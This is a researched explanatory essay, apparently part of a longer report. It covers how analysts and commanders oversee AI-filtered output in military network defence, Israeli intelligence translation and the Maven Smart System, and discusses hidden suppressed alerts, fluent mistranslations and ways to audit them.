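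The second kind of alert would suit the officers in Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* (2026). Colonel Kevin Black, who commands the opposing force at the Army's desert training centre, wants combat leaders to know how well their communications are working and to decide for themselves when to switch to a backup. A radio can show its user how many channels are left without having to transmit. Sending its jamming log to headquarters takes a transmission that an enemy might detect, so a unit in hiding may have to store the log until it is safe to send.

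## Network intrusion monitoring and the alerts analysts never see

An electronic-warfare operator can switch off the filter that hides unimportant signals, but that option is less useful to analysts who guard military computer networks, because the full list of alerts is too long to read. These analysts work in security operations centres, where sensors report suspicious activity and junior analysts decide which reports to close and which to pass to senior colleagues. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022) mentions one centre that handled up to 100 gigabytes of such data a day, and notes that analysts at military centres often rotate to new posts or leave the service.

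### From network traffic to a queue

Signature-based detection compares network activity with stored patterns from known attacks, such as a string of bytes from a particular piece of malware. A match gives the analyst a good idea of what to look for, but the method has no pattern for an attack that nobody has catalogued.

Anomaly-based detection compares activity with a statistical model of what is normal. Suppose a server usually sends 2 gigabytes out of the network each night, with a standard deviation of 0.3. One night it sends 3.5 gigabytes, five standard deviations above the average, and the detector raises an alert. An intruder may be stealing files, or someone may have changed the backup schedule. Intrusion detection systems can combine anomaly detection with other methods, including rules that users write, according to *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on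 analysts.

Official guidance has not kept up. The latest final version of the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from NIST, the US standards agency, dates from 2007. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but later retired the draft because the comments it had received no longer applied to current technology.

Detectors send their alerts to a central system before an analyst sees them. In the workflow that Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues describe, rules or machine learning then correlate and prioritise the alerts. Machine learning systems usually start by grouping alerts. If one infected laptop tries to connect to 300 machines, the software can combine 300 alerts into a single incident. If it puts an unrelated alert in the same group, an analyst who closes the group closes that alert too.

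A ranking model then scores the remaining alerts. Developers can train it on old alerts that analysts marked as real or false, so that it learns which combinations of machine, hour and detector analysts used to take seriously. Finally, the software suppresses alerts that score below a cut-off, which may stay in a database but don't appear in the queue. An analyst looking at the queue cannot tell that an alert was removed, or whether a written rule or a learned model removed it.

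### Why nearly all alerts are false

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, such as logins and connections, and 100 of them are hostile. A detector flags 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alert at random has slightly less than a 1% chance of finding an attack.

Bayes' rule gives this probability directly. With *H* for a hostile event and *A* for an alert,

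P(*H* | *A*) = P(*A* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*A* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*A* | not *H*) P(not *H*)]

= (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or about 0.0098.

P(*H*), the share of events that are hostile before anyone looks at an alert, is the base rate. The alert makes an attack 98 times as likely as it was before, but it was so unlikely to begin with that it remains improbable. People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed in 2000 that, under reasonable assumptions, false alarms are what limits the performance of a detector. Here, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alert a day. Reducing the false ones has a much larger effect:

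| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 91% |

In this literature, "false-alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless events that are wrongly flagged or the share of alerts that are false. The detector in the example has a rate of 1% in the first sense and 99% in the second. *Cry Wolf* uses the second sense when it says that intrusion detection systems often have false-alarm rates above 95%.

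### What a ranked queue leaves out

If a ranking model shows the analyst only the top 200 alerts and keeps 80% of the true ones, the queue contains 79 real attacks and 121 false alerts. About 40% of the queue is then real, compared with 1% before. The model hides the other 9,898 alerts, including 20 real attacks, and nothing in the queue indicates that they exist.

Defenders of such filters rightly reply that nobody could read the full list. Participants in one laboratory experiment needed about 21 seconds to judge a simple alert, and at that speed the day's 10,098 alerts would take about 60 hours. Real alerts take longer. In tests that Bridges and colleagues ran, an analyst without automated help needed about 15 minutes to sort a suspicious file and about an hour to investigate a network alert. An analyst with time for only 200 alerts would find about two attacks by picking at random, while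 the 200 that the ranking model puts first include 79.

This justifies having a filter but doesn't show how well a particular filter is working. Suppose the network changes and the model now keeps only 40% of the true alerts. The queue still has 200 entries, but only about 40 are real, and the filter hides 59 attacks. The analyst finds fewer attacks than usual and could reasonably conclude that the day was quiet.

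Retraining may not correct the problem. An alert that no analyst opens never gets a label, so if the developers retrain the model on analysts' decisions, it learns only from alerts that its earlier version displayed.

### How rare attacks affect the people watching for them

Filtering also changes how well people judge the alerts they do see. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, tested 24 volunteers at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio, recruited from the base and the local population. For 40 minutes the volunteers watched columns of network addresses and port numbers, and pressed a key whenever the newest entry in a column matched one already on the screen. The display updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of the updates contained a match. The volunteers detected these shares of the matches:

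| Speed of the display | 5% of updates contain a match | 20% contain a match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 updates a minute | 56% | 77% |

Each figure comes from only six people. The effect of speed was clear (p < .001) and the effect of rarity less so (p = .05). In the table, rarity seems to matter mainly when the display is fast, but this interaction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). Detection held steady at around 80% for half an hour, then fell to 69% in the last ten minutes, and the researchers suggested 30-minute shifts. They acknowledged that software could easily find such matches, but they meant the task to represent a new attack for which nobody had yet written an automatic check.

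Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found a similar pattern in simulated clerical work with email. Participants handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, when a participant would meet only about three. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. From this, Sawyer and Hancock derive a "prevalence paradox", in which automation that stops most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest.

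The paradox applies to software that blocks attacks automatically, because blocking makes real attacks rarer among the items a person sees. A good ranking model instead removes mostly false alerts, which raises the share of real ones from 1% to 40% in the worked example. If the effect seen with email also holds for alerts, the analyst should do better with the ranked queue than with the full list.

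*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports an experiment with 51 participants from computer security courses, the IT security office and computing mailing lists at a university in North Carolina. They decided which of 50 "impossible travel" alerts to escalate to a senior analyst. One such alert might show an account logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Half the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other, and neither group knew its rate. The typical participant in each group caught about 85% of the real attacks, with no significant difference between the groups. But the group with more false alerts took 40% longer, and only a third of the alerts its median member escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group.

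Most of the gap in escalations follows from Bayes' rule, not from poorer judgement. The first group wrongly escalated roughly a fifth of its false alerts. If the second group had done the same with its 43 false alerts, about 39% of its escalations would have been real, and the actual average was 42%. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alerts correctly, so although the cleaner queue saved the first group time, there is little sign that it improved their judgement.

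Brown, Christensen and Schuster gave undergraduates a simplified network-monitoring task and a software agent that was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable. Trust rose with reliability, as they expected, but performance unexpectedly fell. The students may have put less effort into parts of the task that the agent did not cover. Automation bias is a doubtful explanation, because anyone who followed an agent that was always right should have done well.

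*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarises earlier alarm studies suggesting that people use an error rate sensibly if they know it. Participants who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on it about that often. When they had no way to check alarms, they tended to obey them all or ignore them all.

### What Navy analysts made of learned scores

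The best evidence on military analysts comes from tests that the US Navy sponsored. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* (2020), Oesch, Bridges and colleagues watched six analysts from Navy security centres use two machine-learning tools on a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses at the National Cyber Range in Florida. The first tool, a commercial product, extracted files from network traffic and scored them from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious). The second was Situ, a government tool that scores how unusual each flow of traffic is. The researchers attacked the network for 75 minutes during the test of each tool.

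The researchers explained beforehand how Situ calculates its scores and took questions. Afterwards, only one of the six analysts claimed to understand the calculation. Some did not distinguish unusual activity from malicious activity. The analysts also used the scores differently. One concentrated on scores above a personal threshold, while another looked mainly at which addresses were involved. On average, 57% of the activity that an analyst reported as malicious when using Situ was harmless, compared with 28% for the file scanner.

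The file scanner was easier to use, since analysts could act on a high score without knowing how the model produced it. But it attached a confidence of 100% to every score, which led one analyst to ask, "Why trust this score?" The study found no link between experience and performance, though with only six people it could have missed any link that wasn't very strong. Despite these problems, the analysts were keen to use both tools in their jobs.

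All six knew they were using machine learning, and someone had just explained it to them, but they struggled to work out what a score meant for the next decision. An analyst with a ranked queue may have even less to go on, because an alert's position doesn't show how the model ranked it or how close it came to being hidden.

The Navy also funded the competition that Bridges and colleagues describe, which offered $750,000 to the best tool for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). The results were meant to inform the Navy's purchases. A SOAR tool gathers the data relevant to an alert, runs a prepared series of steps and fills in the ticket, the written record of the investigation. The steps are mostly scripted, so these tools are closer to older automation than to a learned ranking model. Twenty-four people, 21 of them from four Navy security centres, tried six commercial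 products.

None of the six tools slowed investigations down. Sorting a suspicious file, which had taken 15 minutes, became almost instant. But tickets were less accurate with each tool than with none, partly because the software filled in some fields for one investigation and left them blank for the next. Such a ticket looks like an ordinary record, and someone reading it later may not know which fields a person checked. Many of the faults looked fixable, and the researchers had little time to configure each product.

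Before the test, the analysts wanted automation more than any other feature, but after using the tools, several worried that there was too much of it. One asked for "a double check option, in case there was an automation error". Analysts also tended to do slightly worse with the tools they liked better.

The researchers then cut the internet connection, as might well happen to a deployed unit. One tool finished and listed the queries that had failed. Another finished but gave a wrong result, and a third stalled without an error message. An analyst could work around the listed failures but would have trouble noticing the wrong result.

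### Language models and agents in 2026

Soldiers now use language models for similar sorting work. *Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026), an issue of The BYTE, the magazine of the US Army's 780th Military Intelligence Brigade (Cyber), includes an article by First Lieutenant Alexander Enriquez, who asked soldiers in his battalion how they used AI. One network analyst told him that a model had reduced 1,000 documents to ten. The analyst worried about missing something valuable and recommended that a person eventually read all 1,000. A team that follows this advice still saves time when it matters, because it starts with the documents most likely to be valuable. But the advice works only if new material stops arriving, and analysts can't catch up on a network that produces 10,000 alerts a day.

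Enriquez concluded that the soldiers were well aware of AI's limits. His interviews show what they know when asked, which may differ from what they keep in mind during a long shift.

Security centres are also beginning to use agents. A SOAR tool follows steps written in advance, whereas an agent built on a language model can choose its own next query, read the result and write up a conclusion. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) is about deploying one such agent as a companion for security operations centre staff. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) examines the adoption of language models with organisations that opened their operations to the researchers. Malamas and Koutras, in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, note that few studies set in security operations have looked at when analysts trust, doubt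 or challenge an automated recommendation.

Unlike an ordinary filter, an agent that closes an alert can leave a written reason. This helps anyone checking its work later, but a fluent reason can be wrong. Enriquez gives an example from a conversation with a friend. A model had correctly told them that a nautical mile is about 1.15 miles, but when the friend asked why a nautical mile was smaller, the model said that it was indeed smaller. An analyst who asks an agent why an alert is harmless risks getting the same kind of answer, so asking for the evidence on both sides would be safer.

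Today's models are far more capable than the tools the Navy tested, so those tools' error rates are a poor guide to how often current agents err. The ranked-queue calculation still applies to any agent that closes alerts before a person sees them.

### Auditing the suppressed alerts

A security centre can find out what its filter hides by having analysts investigate a random sample of suppressed alerts as if they had appeared in the queue. In the worked example, 20 of the 9,898 suppressed alerts are real attacks, or about one in 495.

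A small audit would reveal very little. Checking ten alerts a day for 30 days gives a sample of 300, which will more likely than not contain no attacks. Finding none would still be consistent with a hidden attack rate of up to about 1%, or 99 attacks a day. Checking fifty a day gives a sample of 1,500, which has a 95% chance of containing at least one attack and would contain three on average. If the analysts do find three, the plausible number of hidden attacks still ranges from about 4 to 58 a day.

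The larger audit would also take up a quarter of the time of an analyst who can handle 200 alerts a day. If the 50 lowest-ranked alerts in the queue include five real attacks, replacing them with 50 random suppressed alerts would mean missing five attacks a day to find one every ten days. Defenders of filtering are therefore right that random audits are a poor way to catch intruders. The audits are still useful for measuring the filter's performance and for labelling alerts that the model would otherwise never learn from. A centre could save analyst time by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where hidden attacks are probably most common, provided that it corrects for this when it estimates the total.

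Another way to measure the filter is to add known test attacks. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into a security centre's systems and scoring what the analysts report. If a centre injected 100 test attacks and 80 reached the queue, it could estimate that the filter keeps 80% of attacks, give or take eight percentage points, with far less work than the random audit. The estimate would cover only the kinds of attack the testers had thought of, so the centre would still need random audits for the rest. *SAIBERSOC* compares two set-ups that differ in the number of irrelevant alerts but keep all the relevant ones. That design can show the benefit of removing irrelevant alerts, but not the harm done by a filter that also removes real attacks.

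Auditors face a severe prevalence effect. Real attacks make up 0.2% of the suppressed alerts, well below the 1% at which Sawyer and Hancock's participants did worst. Auditors who have closed several hundred false alerts in a row may close a real one too, which would make the filter look better than it is. Mixing test attacks into the audit sample would make targets less rare and show how many of the test attacks auditors catch. Sawyer and colleagues suggest artificial signals for ordinary monitoring, but warn that these also lead people to raise more false alarms.

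Analysts at the queue could also see the audit results. A line above the list might read "9,898 alerts hidden today; an estimated 4 to 58 a day are real, based on last month's audit". This would give analysts a reason not to treat a short list of real alerts as proof that there are few attacks, though it would not help them find any particular attack.

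## Machine translation and unlabelled AI findings in Israeli intelligence

Unlike a network analyst, who knows that software raised the alert on the screen, the reader of a translated phone call may not know that software was involved, because fluent Hebrew looks the same whether a linguist or a program wrote it. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), uses machine learning to transcribe, translate and search Arabic calls and messages. Israeli officers use the results to choose people to arrest and targets to bomb.

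Most public knowledge of this work comes from three press investigations published between December 2024 and March 2025, all of which rely heavily on anonymous insiders. One contains the most direct testimony so far that senior officers received findings without knowing which came from AI.

### From a phone call to a file

Speech recognition turns the recording into written Arabic. Its typical error is a misheard word, but some models also write down things that nobody said. According to an Associated Press investigation of February 2025, OpenAI has acknowledged that its model Whisper can do this, and that the invented text can include racial commentary and violent rhetoric. Models like Whisper predict each word partly from the sound and partly from the words they have already written, so when the audio is noisy or faint they may rely on the earlier words alone. An invented threat in an intelligence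 transcript is worse than a gap, because a gap shows the reader that something is missing. The company data behind the investigation does not identify which OpenAI models the Israeli military used, so it does not show that text invented by Whisper reached Israeli files.

Machine translation then turns the Arabic into Hebrew. It typically errs by picking the wrong meaning of an ambiguous or colloquial phrase. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) notes that the officers chose not to consult an Arabic speaker first.

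Officers can search the translations for words that interest them, but a search matches only the literal words. A person familiar with Unit 8200's work told the Washington Post, for an investigation published in December 2024, that Hamas members often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb. A search for "bomb" misses those calls, and a search for "watermelon" also returns calls about the fruit.

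Finally, the system attaches the call to a person's profile, along with its time and the names and numbers of the people on the line. The typical error at this step is to file harmless material as evidence. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he caught one such mistake, a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic that was attached to several people's profiles. It listed at least 1,000 students taking an exam and was the only supposedly incriminating item in those profiles.

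An officer can see from a profile that a call took place without knowing what the speakers said. Listening to the recording or opening the translated transcript takes an extra step, according to *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), a shorter article from the same investigation.

### How the errors add up

Suppose that each step works fairly well on its own:

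| Step | Typical error | Right at this step | Right so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Misheard or invented words | 95% | 95% |
| Translation | Wrong meaning of a word | 90% | 86% |
| Search and filing | Harmless call filed as evidence, or a relevant one missed | 90% | 77% |

The final figure is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, which assumes that errors at different steps are independent. About 230 calls in 1,000 would then contain an error. Real errors probably overlap, because a bad line or a strong dialect causes trouble at every step. The share of calls that come through correctly would be 90% if errors overlapped as much as possible and 75% if they never overlapped.

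The reader cannot pick out mistranslated calls by their style, because a translation model tends to turn even a garbled transcript into grammatical Hebrew that hides the garbling.

Searching also makes errors more common among the calls people read, because it selects calls that sound alarming. Suppose 20 calls in 1,000 concern weapons. The software preserves this meaning in 18 of them, but it wrongly makes 1% of the other 980, or about ten calls, sound like talk of weapons. A search would return 28 calls, more than a third of them innocent, even though the software was right about weapons in nearly 99% of all calls. An Arabic speaker could remove the innocent ones by checking the 28 against the recordings, but would miss the two weapons calls mistranslated as harmless, because nobody would have a reason to open them.

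### Findings without a source

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the IDF's systems and obtained documents. Two former senior military leaders described an internal audit of AI tools that process Arabic, in which auditors found that some tools failed to interpret important slang words and phrases. Two people also said that auditors had found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been.

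A commander who had heard about these problems could have treated machine-read Arabic with more caution, but only if he could tell which findings rested on it. An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the material behind it, but according to the Post, the daily intelligence reports on potential targets did not show senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, and added, "I'm not even sure the person preparing the report knew the difference."

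The commanders must have known that their intelligence service used AI, since its leaders promoted the technology and the IDF advertised it. But they weren't told where each finding came from. The analysts' software had this information, and the reports left it out. If the official was right about the people who prepared the reports, a commander could not have found out by asking them.

This testimony comes closer to showing unnoticed AI than anything known about Patriot, the F-35 or the Navy's network tools, but it is still anonymous recollection, apparently from two former officials. One of them voiced a doubt about the reports' authors but did not claim to have checked. The article gives no number of reports, no clear period and no example of a commander who decided differently because the source was missing.

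The sources may also have been biased. Under Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, the unit cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, according to three of the people interviewed. Two former senior commanders attributed Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 in significant part to the emphasis on AI. People who had lost an internal argument might remember the reports as worse than they were. But senior officials were well placed to know what the reports looked like, and Israelis who describe military technology without government approval risk prosecution. One could test the claim by asking commanders to mark which findings in old reports came from software.

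The IDF told the Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation. The officer could do so without knowing that a program had produced the finding behind it.

The same article includes testimony about soldiers who knew they were using AI but did not check its output properly. Lavender is a program that scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. Analysts originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm its predictions. Two people said the IDF reduced this to one at the start of the war in Gaza, and a soldier said poorly trained colleagues had sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. An "AI" label would have given these soldiers no new information. They needed time, training and a firm rule requiring them to check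 Lavender's predictions.

### Mistranslations and the people who check them

The Associated Press (AP) interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of American technology companies, and saw internal company data. In March 2024 the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence nearly 200 times as much as before the October attack, and it heavily used transcription and translation tools. Nearly three months after the AP's investigation, Microsoft said it had supplied the Israeli military with AI services, including language translation, Fortune reported.

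These figures show how much the military used the tools, but not how often the tools were wrong. The main evidence on errors comes from one intelligence officer, who said he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on incorrect translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case he described, the software chose the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can refer to either a payment or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person verifying the translation did not notice at first. The officer happened to be there and caught the mistake, but people who had only talked about payments could have ended up on target lists.

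That error was a near miss. The officer's broader statement about targeting mistakes is more serious, but it includes no numbers, dates or names of victims.

The Israeli military replied that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated phone conversation or other intelligence that it uses to identify a target, and that analysts examine targets independently, together with high-ranking officers. The officer's story is consistent with this, since somebody did check the translation, but it also suggests how such a check can fail. A reviewer who has already read the Hebrew translation has one meaning in mind, and the Arabic word can have that meaning. Only the rest of the conversation shows that it is the wrong one.

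There was also more to check. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, and that the military now approves hundreds a week. Unit 8200 was meanwhile cutting its Arabic specialists, according to the Washington Post's sources. Sariel had written in a book that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. This gives a reason to ask how long officers spent on each call, though it doesn't prove that they skipped the review.

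Another traditional safeguard required analysts to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources. This protects less well against mistranslation if the same model translated both. A model that does not know a slang term may mistranslate it in two separate calls, and the second mistake then looks like confirmation of the first, much as a duplicate radar report can look like a second detection in sensor fusion.

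After a mistaken strike, even insiders may be unable to say whether software was at fault. In November 2023 an Israeli airstrike hit a car in southern Lebanon and killed three girls and their grandmother. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed to the Associated Press that it was a mistake. An intelligence officer thought AI had probably pinpointed a house, but said the error could have happened at any point, including in the choice of vehicle. The military denied using AI during the strike itself and would not say whether AI had helped select the target. An investigator would need the provenance of each piece of information to tell whether the error lay in a translation, an address or the choice of car.

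### Commanders who read intercepts without Arabic

The military's safeguard depends on an Arabic speaker reviewing the software's output before a decision is made, but in the occupied West Bank this review may not happen. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian from March 2025, describes small language models that transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and make it searchable. According to its intelligence sources, commanders can read raw intercepts in Hebrew and choose suspects for arrest without knowing Arabic or asking Unit 8200's language centres for the material.

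This does not necessarily contradict the military's reply to the Associated Press, which mentioned identifying targets, because the military may apply a different rule to arrests. The IDF told +972 and its partners only that professionals lead a rigorous process whenever it uses such tools.

The sources were more concerned about the number of arrests in the West Bank than about accuracy. Several said that a vague suspicion is often enough to hold a Palestinian without charge for six months, a term the authorities can extend. Software that finds more angry sentences can therefore lead to more arrests even if it translates every sentence correctly.

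Unit 8200 was also training a large language model on Arabic text drawn partly from intercepted conversations, which one source said totalled 100 billion words. An officer who presented himself as the project's leader said in a 2024 lecture that existing models could process only standard Arabic, used in news and formal documents, but not the spoken dialects. Training on real conversations could therefore correct the weakness with slang that the auditors had found. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

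The sources expected officers to ask this model about particular people. A keyword search returns a list of calls that the officer can open and check. A chatbot asked whether two men have ever met may search and interpret the conversations itself, then answer "yes". Unless it also lists the calls it used, the officer sees the conclusion but not the sentence behind it, which may have been mistranslated.

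### Whether readers notice a fluent mistake

Researchers have measured in experiments how often readers accept wrong translations, which press accounts cannot show. The participants knew they were reading machine translation and still missed errors, so the results do not show how people behave when they think a linguist wrote the text.

In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), 89 people in the United States read five translated news passages and rated their trust in the system before and after seeing a human translation of each. Everyone saw the same good translations of all but the fourth passage. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 28 saw a fluent but wrong one, and 32 saw a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation (p < .001). It fell by only 0.21 after the fluent but wrong one, which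 was not significantly different from the change among those who saw a good translation (p = .18).

These readers were shown a correct human translation, which an intelligence officer without Arabic does not have. Even so, their average trust in the wrong translation was 3.00 before they saw the human version and 3.11 afterwards. They may not have realised that the two versions conflicted, because Martindale and Carpuat did not test whether they had understood the human one. They also had nothing at stake and saw only one example of each kind of error. The pilot is good evidence that clumsy language lowers readers' trust, but weaker evidence that they would ignore a wrong meaning they had noticed.

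Clumsy language used to be a crude warning of mistranslation, but translation software now produces it less often. *When Good MT Goes Bad*, Martindale's dissertation, compares older statistical systems with early neural ones, which produce smoother text. It reports that the neural systems were consistently more prone to fluent but wrong output. Improving a system's overall quality, for instance by adapting it to the subject matter, reduced these errors.

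Martindale and colleagues tested how many poor machine translations readers would believe. They asked 63 professional translators to rate machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English. The translators first saw only the English and judged how likely its meaning was to match the original, then compared the two. They had believed 22% of the inadequate translations overall and 26% of those from Arabic, the highest share of the three languages. One line, about a film called "Sputnik" that survived a fire because its negative was elsewhere, was translated as "'putnik' was an interactive film".

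About 41% of the Arabic translations counted as inadequate, and roughly one line in ten was both inadequate and believable. A line counted as inadequate if it scored below the raters' own average, so some of these lines may have had only minor faults. The Arabic system was trained on far more text than the other two. The researchers suggest that this may have improved its translations overall while making its mistakes more believable.

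### A test with working intelligence analysts

The best experimental evidence on professional readers comes from *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025). Martindale and Carpuat tested 26 analysts from a US intelligence agency who had at least three months' experience sorting machine-translated text and knew little or no Persian. The analysts read comments from Persian-language news sites about the war in Ukraine, or about Hezbollah and Islamic State. They marked each comment as relevant or as nothing to report, then recorded whom it concerned and whether the opinion was positive or negative.

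Twelve of the analysts worked with one neural translation at a time. They identified the subject correctly in nearly 80% of cases, the attitude in 70.5%, and relevance in at least 70%. Since 32 of the 61 comments were relevant, guessing would have been right about relevance roughly half the time. Bad translation explains only some of their errors, because accuracy on attitude differed by 4.8 percentage points between well and badly translated comments. Short, informal comments with little context are also hard to interpret in any language.

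The other 14 analysts saw translations from two neural systems side by side and judged relevance significantly better. A second translation shows readers where the systems disagree, just as an F-16's separate displays show where its sensors disagree. Martindale and Carpuat chose systems with different training data because two models trained on the same data might make the same mistake.

An old rule-based system also helped analysts identify whom a comment was about. Its English is awkward, but it prints the possible meanings of an ambiguous word separated by a slash, such as "who/when". A display like that might have shown the Israeli checker "grip/payment" and prompted a second look at the conversation.

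In the American workflow, analysts use machine translation only to decide which documents to keep. A human translator then works on those documents before their contents reach an intelligence report. A mistranslation can still lead an analyst to discard something important, or waste a translator's time, but it is unlikely to reach a commander as fact. The West Bank commanders in +972's account, by contrast, read the machine translation directly.

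### Language models and aids for the reader

The translations in the analyst study predate language models. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models, including Llama 3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, to produce some of the translations in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*. In their study, 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington each read four Spanish messages with English translations. A fictional woman described places she had been in the museum, and visitors chose the matching picture from two. The second and third translations contained errors. One message meant "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages", but the translation began with "Write", which pointed visitors towards a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

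The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate any kind of wrong translation significantly lower than the correct ones. They missed even the clumsy English that other English speakers had noticed during preparation of the material. When an error affected the choice of picture, visitors with little or no Spanish chose wrongly more often, but those who knew Spanish well did not. Confidence did not vary significantly with the type of error. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people often relied on the translation because they had no means of judging it, rather than because they were sure it was right.

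The game had no stakes, and most of the visitors knew at least some Spanish. They also learned after each choice whether it was right. Those misled by an error were slightly less willing to use the translator again than those who had seen a harmless error (2.90 against 3.00 on a five-point scale). Intelligence officers seldom get such prompt feedback, and an officer who wrongly suspects someone because of a mistranslation may never learn of the mistake.

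Software can help readers judge a translation, depending on the kind of help it gives. For *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether machine translations of health advice were safe to send to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were unsafe. Participants decided first on their own and then with one of four aids. A language model's written assessment and a translation of the Spanish back into English each improved their decisions significantly, but highlighting suspected errors did not.

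The most effective aid was a table of questions about the text. For each question, it showed the answer from the original beside the answer from the back-translation, so readers could spot discrepancies themselves. The highlights and written assessments, which gave a direct judgement of quality, caused more people to switch from a right decision to a wrong one.

These participants could read the original but not the translation. A commander who does not know Arabic can read only the Hebrew translation, so translating it back into Arabic would only give him another text he cannot read. Software could answer the same questions from the Arabic recording and from the Hebrew text, then show him both sets of answers in Hebrew. But the answers from the recording would also depend on speech recognition and translation, so they would be a useful check only if a different model produced them.

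No experiment published in 2026 appears to have tested readers on translations from current language models, which are much better than those in the 2025 studies and presumably make fewer mistakes. If each of the three steps in the earlier example were right 99% of the time, about three calls in 100 would contain an error, instead of 23. But the prevalence effect could lead Arabic-speaking reviewers to miss a larger share of these rarer errors. An intelligence unit could check for this by planting mistranslations, much as a security centre can with test attacks.

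## The Maven Smart System and the 2026 war with Iran

The Maven Smart System combines many of the components described so far in one program. It finds vehicles in images, merges reports from many sensors, plots the results on a shared map and proposes ways to strike targets. More recently, it has also answered questions through a language model. From 28 February 2026, US forces used it to plan strikes on Iran. That first day, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, and politicians and reporters have asked ever since whether AI played a part.

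Maven began in 2017, when intelligence analysts could spend sixteen hours a day watching drone video for small anomalies. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main company behind it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the platform had over 50,000 users, from operators in the field to the president (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

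### What each layer puts on the screen

The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute that drew on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. It contains a good deal about what users see and much less about how the display marks AI output.

| Layer | What the user sees | Sign that AI produced it |
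|---|---|---|
| Image detectors | A labelled box on a satellite image or drone video | Yes, the box is yellow |
| Data feeds | Reports from 179 sources in 2024, and more since | Not publicly described |
| Fusion and shared map | One map covering all the sources | Not publicly described |
| Target workflow | Aircraft or other weapons ranked for a strike | It appears as a recommendation |
| Language models | Answers to typed questions, and the output of tools that staff build | Obvious in a conversation, not described for the tools |

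The yellow box shows the analyst that a model made the detection, and the analyst can still inspect the image underneath. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a demonstration that Palantir posted in March 2026, in which Stanley showed the software moving potential targets into a workflow for military leaders to consider. No public account indicates whether a leader at the end of that workflow can still see that a model found the target, or who checked it.

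Maven can also take in output from other companies' AI systems. In an example CSIS describes, it received detections from one such system and passed them to a language model, which answered questions about them. A user who reads the answer knows that a language model wrote it, but the detections came from a second model, which may have been wrong for different reasons.

In the target workflow, the user picks a target and compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. A pilot or planner could check those figures but would find it harder to check how the algorithm weighs them against each other. No public account describes that weighting.

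### Twenty people in place of two thousand

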